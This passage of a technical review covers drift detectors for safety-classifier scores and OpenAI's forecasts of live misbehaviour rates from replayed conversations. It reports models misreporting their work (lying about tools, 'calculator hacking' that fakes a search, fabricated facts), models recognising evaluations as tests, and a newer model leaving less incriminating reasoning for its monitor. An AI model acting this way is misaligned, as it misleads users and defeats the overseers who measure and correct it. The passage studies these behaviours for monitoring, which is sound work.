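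### A larger reference instead of a different test

An earlier version of Leong's paper reported that a betting test detected small shares better than the window test. Leong has withdrawn that claim because the two tests had different references. The betting test used the average of 500 harmless scores, while the window test used only the first 100 scores of each stream.

With those references, when the share of shifted prompts rose to 30%, the betting test detected the change in all ten streams and the window test in four. Leong then gave the window test the same 500 scores. Its threshold fell from 0.29 to 0.19, and it detected all ten changes after an average of 72 prompts, compared with 123 for the betting test. On 120 streams with abrupt shifts, the window test took an average of 28 prompts to detect the change, and the betting test took 36.

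The correction has a practical use. Since classifier scores need no human labels, an operator can make the reference much larger at little cost.

Leong also found a programming error in an intermediate version of the betting test, which let each bet depend on the observation it was betting on. That version raised a false alarm in 40% of simulated runs of 500 fair coin flips, compared with 0.7% for the corrected version.

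### Harmless traffic from mixed sources

The harmless prompts in the main experiment all came from one research data set. A public chatbot also receives long conversations and requests for stories and code, and a classifier may score these differently even when they are all safe. To test the effect, Leong assembled 3,768 prompts from five sources, with about half from the original data set, and scored them with DeBERTa.

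The window test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. After Leong recalibrated the threshold on the mixed prompts, it fell to 2.6%.

Real traffic could cause more false alarms than Leong's mixture did. Leong left out every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, which removed 62% of the creative-writing prompts. The remaining ones had low scores but still differed enough from the reference to be the main cause of the false alarms. Creative writing made up only about 7% of the final mixture, and its share would be much larger on a service popular with novelists.

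Recalibration can also hide real shifts, as it did on the electricity data. Leong did not report how many shifts the recalibrated test could still detect.

It's unclear how CUSUM behaves on mixed traffic. Its false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in the run that produced the window test's figures, but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment. Leong did not find the reason for the difference and does not claim that CUSUM is robust.

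The high rate is plausible, since CUSUM's total drifts upward when the reference is too low. An operator should run CUSUM on a long stretch of ordinary traffic before relying on it.

For services whose harmless traffic drifts over many months, Leong recommends updating the reference as the traffic changes. That would bring back ADWIN's weakness, so the operator would also need a frozen reference.

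### Embeddings and confidence

An operator who runs the classifier can also monitor its embeddings of the prompts. Leong tested these with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which uses a measure of similarity between two embeddings:

MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel on average. If the new prompts resemble one another more than they resemble the old ones, the result is positive. MMD can detect a change in the kind of prompt even when the classifier's scores stay the same.

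MMD detected the shift in all 120 streams that Leong tried, always after exactly 100 prompts. That was the earliest possible point, because the program tested only full windows of 100 prompts that began at or after the shift. MMD therefore only had to distinguish 100 shifted prompts from harmless ones, which is easy, and the result doesn't show whether it can detect a shift when only a small share of the prompts in a window have shifted. False-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 10%, but each was calculated from only 30 windows.

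Other monitors based on embeddings can miss a change in how common each class is. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the topic of a news article. When the mix of topics changed but the articles within each topic did not, detectors that used embeddings or the model's confidence raised an alarm in at most 1% of streams. A test that counted the predicted topics detected 95% of these changes with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 articles.

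The embedding detector measured how far each article was from its nearest neighbours in the reference, and every article was still close to them. MMD might have done better because it compares whole distributions. Confidence failed because it is the probability of whichever answer the model prefers, so a confident "safe" and a confident "unsafe" can have the same value. Monitoring the probability of "unsafe", as Leong did, is better for a safety classifier.

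Saeed and colleagues also had trouble with calibration. They set every threshold for at most 5% false alarms, but on fresh streams the rate reached 10% for the test that counted topics.

### Detecting a classifier that has started to fail

Leong's streams changed the prompts while the classifiers stayed the same. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) instead simulated an update to the underlying language model. They trained a toxicity classifier on the model's embeddings of online comments, then added noise to the embeddings. The classifier's ability to separate toxic from harmless comments fell to chance, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. It was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors.

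Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise as turning each embedding by about one degree. But by their own formula, random noise of that size in 896 dimensions turns an embedding by about 31 degrees, so the collapse is less surprising than it sounds. They also caution that real updates may have different effects.

Half of their test comments were toxic, which makes this kind of failure harder to detect from scores. On a service where nearly all traffic is harmless, a classifier that began to flag half of everything would change its score distribution greatly, and Leong's test would probably raise an alarm within a few hundred conversations. The distribution would hardly change, however, if the classifier began to label everything safe. An operator can catch both failures by rerunning the classifier on a fixed set of labelled examples after every model update, as Li did with a language-model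 judge.

Between updates, an operator can monitor estimates of whether the classifier's verdicts are correct. Sandoval and Topcu trained a small model to make these estimates from the classifier's internal state, using examples labelled under the operator's own safety policy. A CUSUM test then raises an alarm when low estimates become more common. The test tracks "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts separately, so an alarm also indicates whether the classifier is missing harm or blocking harmless content.

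They tested the method on Llama Guard 3 with ten categories of harm that they had left out of the small model's training. As the share of traffic from a new category rose, the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. For individual categories, the median ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%. A rare harm would make up a much smaller share of traffic. The method works only if the operator can read the classifier's internal state, and it would miss a new kind of error that left the estimates unchanged.

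## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates from past traffic

Most of the monitors described so far compare live traffic with earlier live traffic, because safety evaluations rarely use prompts that represent ordinary use. OpenAI has tried to build an evaluation that does, using a method called deployment simulation. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI has it respond to recent conversations that users had with the previous one. The share of bad answers is a forecast of the new model's misbehaviour rate in live use, which OpenAI can check after release.

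### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues, who developed the method at OpenAI, describe five steps:

1. Sample recent conversations at random. Keep each one up to a message from the user, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a grading rule for each kind of misbehaviour, and record the share of responses that break it as the forecast.
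5. After the release, apply the same rules to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, starting with GPT-5 in August 2025 and ending with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the others. An OpenAI model graded the responses in 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine cover deception, such as inventing the results of a search.

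The sample leaves out users who do not let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It also leaves out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from employees, enterprise customers, the API and the coding agent Codex. The forecasts therefore apply to only part of live use.

The simulation also stops after one response. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several responses, but stopping after one leaves out the user's reaction, which mattered in the sycophancy case.

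Williams and colleagues made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the live results. They registered a first set on March 6, before the model's release, and replaced it on April 20 after improving the simulation. They first looked at the live results on April 21. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 responses.

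| Category | GPT-5.2 live rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 live rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, which had a live rate 21 times the forecast. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

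Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Both methods cover nine categories, giving 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the live misbehaviour rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

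Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremism. No model failed on any of the set's extremism prompts, so the set predicted no change in that category. Without extremism, the forecasts from past traffic were right nine times out of ten and the Challenging Prompts seven times out of ten, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts can reach a high correlation without a simulation, because misbehaviours that are common in one release tend to be common in the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for copying the GPT-5.2 rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports a median error of a factor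 of 1.5 across all the forecasts. Copying the GPT-5.2 rates would also have given a median error of about a factor of 1.5 for GPT-5.4.

Williams and colleagues found a similar result in a test they had registered in advance, which scored each forecast by the probability it had given to the number of cases that later occurred. The simulation beat the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). That average depends heavily on a few categories. The simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded, and a much worse one if lying about tools were excluded.

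The simulation beat the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. The better result in the first group is weaker support for the simulation than it seems, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories chosen because they changed.

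### Changed conversations and imperfect simulation

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different prompts. It can also be wrong because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the live service. In the notation from the start of the report, let P₀ be the old conversations and Pₜ the new ones, and let g(x) be the simulated misbehaviour rate on prompt x and h(x) the live one. Then

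live rate − forecast = Σ Pₜ(x) (h(x) − g(x)) + Σ (Pₜ(x) − P₀(x)) g(x)

The first sum is the error from the simulated environment and the second the error from changed conversations. To separate them, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own live conversations. The conversations are of the same kind, so any gap between the simulated and live rates must come from the environment or from chance. The researchers measured both errors as ratios and found that the two sometimes partly cancelled.

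Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A monitor that checks only prompts could not have detected this main source of error.

An error of 2.5 times is still large for a safety monitor. In the running example, the live rate could be 2.5 harmful responses per 1,000 when the forecast was 1, which is a bigger change than the doubling the detectors were meant to find. The 2.5 times figure also comes from a single release, about three months after the previous one.

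Williams and colleagues suspect that much of the environment error arose because they generated responses with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected. Tools are a harder problem because a coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files and online services, and it would be dangerous to let an unreleased model act on the real ones.

They therefore had a second model imitate the tools' replies. To measure realism, they showed a judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same coding task and asked which was real. At first, the judge chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could also use the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool calls, and read-only access to online services, the share rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

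### Rates that move within one release

Williams and colleagues also tracked weekly misbehaviour rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The median variation within a release was larger than the median variation between consecutive releases. Variation between releases was larger only above the 75th percentile.

This casts doubt on the stationarity that most change detectors assume. If these results are typical, a detector that takes its reference from the first week of a release could raise an alarm in the fifth week even though the model has not changed. The alarm would be statistically correct, but the operator might get one like it every few weeks. A frozen reference has the same problem, so its tolerance should be at least as wide as the ordinary weekly variation.

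OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these releases, which may have caused some of the variation. Chance probably contributed too. The 200,000 GPT-5 conversations span almost 14 weeks, or about 14,500 a week if spread evenly. A misbehaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would then appear only once or twice a week, and its weekly rate could easily double or fall to zero by chance. The finding is therefore more reliable for common misbehaviours than for rare ones.

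Williams and colleagues drew past conversations from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but they now think the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

### Evaluations that models recognise as tests

The mismatch between evaluations and live use on the day of release is usually hard to measure. Williams and colleagues estimated it by asking GPT-5.2 to classify complete records of its own work as real use or a test. The tests included two groups of alignment evaluations, which look for scheming and for cheating on tasks, and four sets of coding or question-answering problems.

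The model classified 98.9% to 100% of the records in every group of evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

These figures put a lower limit on the total variation distance between evaluation prompts and live prompts. The probability of any event, including the model calling a prompt a test, can differ between two distributions by at most that distance. The distance is therefore at least 0.989 − 0.054, or about 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. GPT-5.2 wrote the responses in both cases, so the difference must come from the prompts and the setting. With a distance this large, the bound from the first section barely limits how far the live harm rate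 can be from the evaluated one.

A model may recognise a test when asked without behaving differently because of it. But in the alignment evaluations, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included an unprompted mention of a possible alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of live conversations. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the misbehaviour rate measured in evaluations is too low from the first day of deployment.

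Simulated conversations did much better. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, close to the rate for real ones.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues made forecasts from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 across three releases, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

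Prompts changed so much within WildChat's 13 months that an input detector would almost certainly raise an alarm over a gap of two or three years. Yet the forecasts became only moderately less accurate. Old prompts can even reveal a new fault. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at a rate similar to that in live use.

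The average covers categories with very different errors. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with tools and agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. The WildChat conversations resemble ordinary chat well enough, but not the work that people now give to agents. About two-thirds of them had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

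Outside researchers also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge deception. When Williams and colleagues hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Using a forecast as the reference for a live test

Williams and colleagues compare each forecast with the live rate once, over a fixed two-week period, and do not run a sequential test. The example here is inferred from their published rates and describes what such a test would probably have shown.

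Suppose OpenAI graded 50,000 responses a day, roughly its sampling rate for GPT-5.4 traffic, and updated a CUSUM test for each of the 20 categories daily. To allow for forecast errors, it would set the old rate, p₀, at twice the forecast and the rate to detect, p₁, at four times the forecast. A threshold of 8.9 would limit the 20 tests together to about one false alarm a year, if the responses are independent and no true rate exceeds its p₀.

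| Category | Forecast per 100,000 | Live rate per 100,000 | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | Alarm within a day or two |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | Alarm after about 12 days |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | Alarm after about four weeks |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | Probably no alarm for months |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | No alarm |

An alarm from this test would mean that the forecast no longer describes live use, or never did. Using the forecast also prevents alarms over changes the developer already expects. If OpenAI had used the GPT-5.2 rates instead of the forecast, with the same settings, the test for lying about tools would have raised an alarm within about two days, over a rise the simulation had predicted almost exactly.

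With this tolerance, the test can miss a large absolute gap between the live rate and the forecast. Fabricated facts had the largest such gap of any category, at 195 per 100,000 above the forecast, but their live rate was only 2.5 times the forecast and would probably not have triggered the test. An operator might prefer a tighter limit for common misbehaviours and a looser one for rare ones, whose forecasts are less precise. If the simulation used all 200,000 or so GPT-5.2 conversations, the extremism forecast came from only about two flagged responses. The true simulated rate could then plausibly be as high as 3.6 per 100,000, which is above the p₀ of 2.6 in the example.

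Human labelling alone would be too slow for harms this rare, so the test would have to use an automatic grader. If the grader stays the same, its usual mistakes affect the forecast and the live rate in much the same way.

### Measuring again instead of waiting for an alarm

A developer that can grade hundreds of thousands of responses may not need a change detector. It can grade a new random sample each week and compare its harm rate with the forecast. At a harm rate of 1 per 1,000, a sample of 50,000 would contain about 50 harmful responses, give or take seven, so a doubling of the rate would be obvious.

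Grading a sample of conversations shows whether and by how much the rate has changed. The method doesn't require a stable rate, and it allows conversations to depend on one another if the operator draws the sample after the week has ended. However, grading costs money, and the operator gets no warning between samples. Changes in rare harms are also hard to detect. At a rate of 10 per 100,000, a sample of 50,000 conversations would contain about five cases, and a doubling could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

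Replaying conversations can then help find the cause of a rise. The developer could run the launch version of the model on this week's prompts and on prompts from launch week. If it misbehaves more often on the new prompts, the change in use is at least partly responsible. If the current version misbehaves more often than the launch version on the same prompts, the system has changed. Both comparisons are between simulations, so they avoid some of the environment error that affected the GPT-5.4 forecasts.

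Both replay and fresh samples can miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would occur about every ten days on a service with a million conversations a day, but a simulation of a million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting for the bias.

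That would not help with harms that depend on a new tool, because nobody could have asked the old model to use it. For the same reason, past traffic gives little information about tasks that people will attempt only once a model is much more capable.

Searching for new misbehaviours is a partial answer, and a change detector can't do it. Williams and colleagues report that their automatic search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking was the only significant new form of misalignment they knew of in that traffic, so the search has had only one real test.

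### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish simulated rates in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that GPT-5.5 would produce harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 responses, before other safeguards. OpenAI called the method experimental and warned of significant bias in some estimates. It also predicted that GPT-5.5 would fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but suggested that removing personal details from conversations might have caused false flags. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, replied that a developer without time to investigate such a flaw has to assume the worst case until it has done so.

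In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put harassment at 8.6 per 100,000 responses for the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment when it ran both models through the same updated simulation, so most of the fall from 56 to 8.6 seems to come from changes in how it measured harassment. Those changes also kept OpenAI from fairly checking its GPT-5.5 forecasts against live rates, so the fifth step of the method failed for that release.

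For the July card, OpenAI checked the quality of the simulation more carefully by having GPT-5.5 answer its own past conversations again and comparing the results with the live rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment, and several of the misalignment errors were larger than chance would explain. The card reported four statistically significant changes between the two models, including a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. However, OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, which could produce up to two false findings on average across 20 categories.

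Four weeks later, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT under the same name. The July forecast did not cover this update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the update, reports results on deliberately difficult prompts instead of a simulated forecast. In adversarial conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of the updated model's responses were unsafe, compared with 3.3% for the previous ChatGPT model. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm in online experiments with real users, and said it would investigate the difference. An operator who used the adversarial result as a reference for live traffic would have expected a threefold rise that the online experiments did not show.

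OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) applied the method to 54,218 past coding tasks by OpenAI's own employees. The monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the tasks were independent, a gap this large would be very unlikely by chance. OpenAI cautions that the result is mainly evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers give the model different work.

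Astra, the newer model, may also have been more likely to recognise the simulation as a test. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags.

That check covers only awareness that the models put into words. The monitor also relies on a model's written reasoning to identify misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Flags may therefore have fallen partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour.
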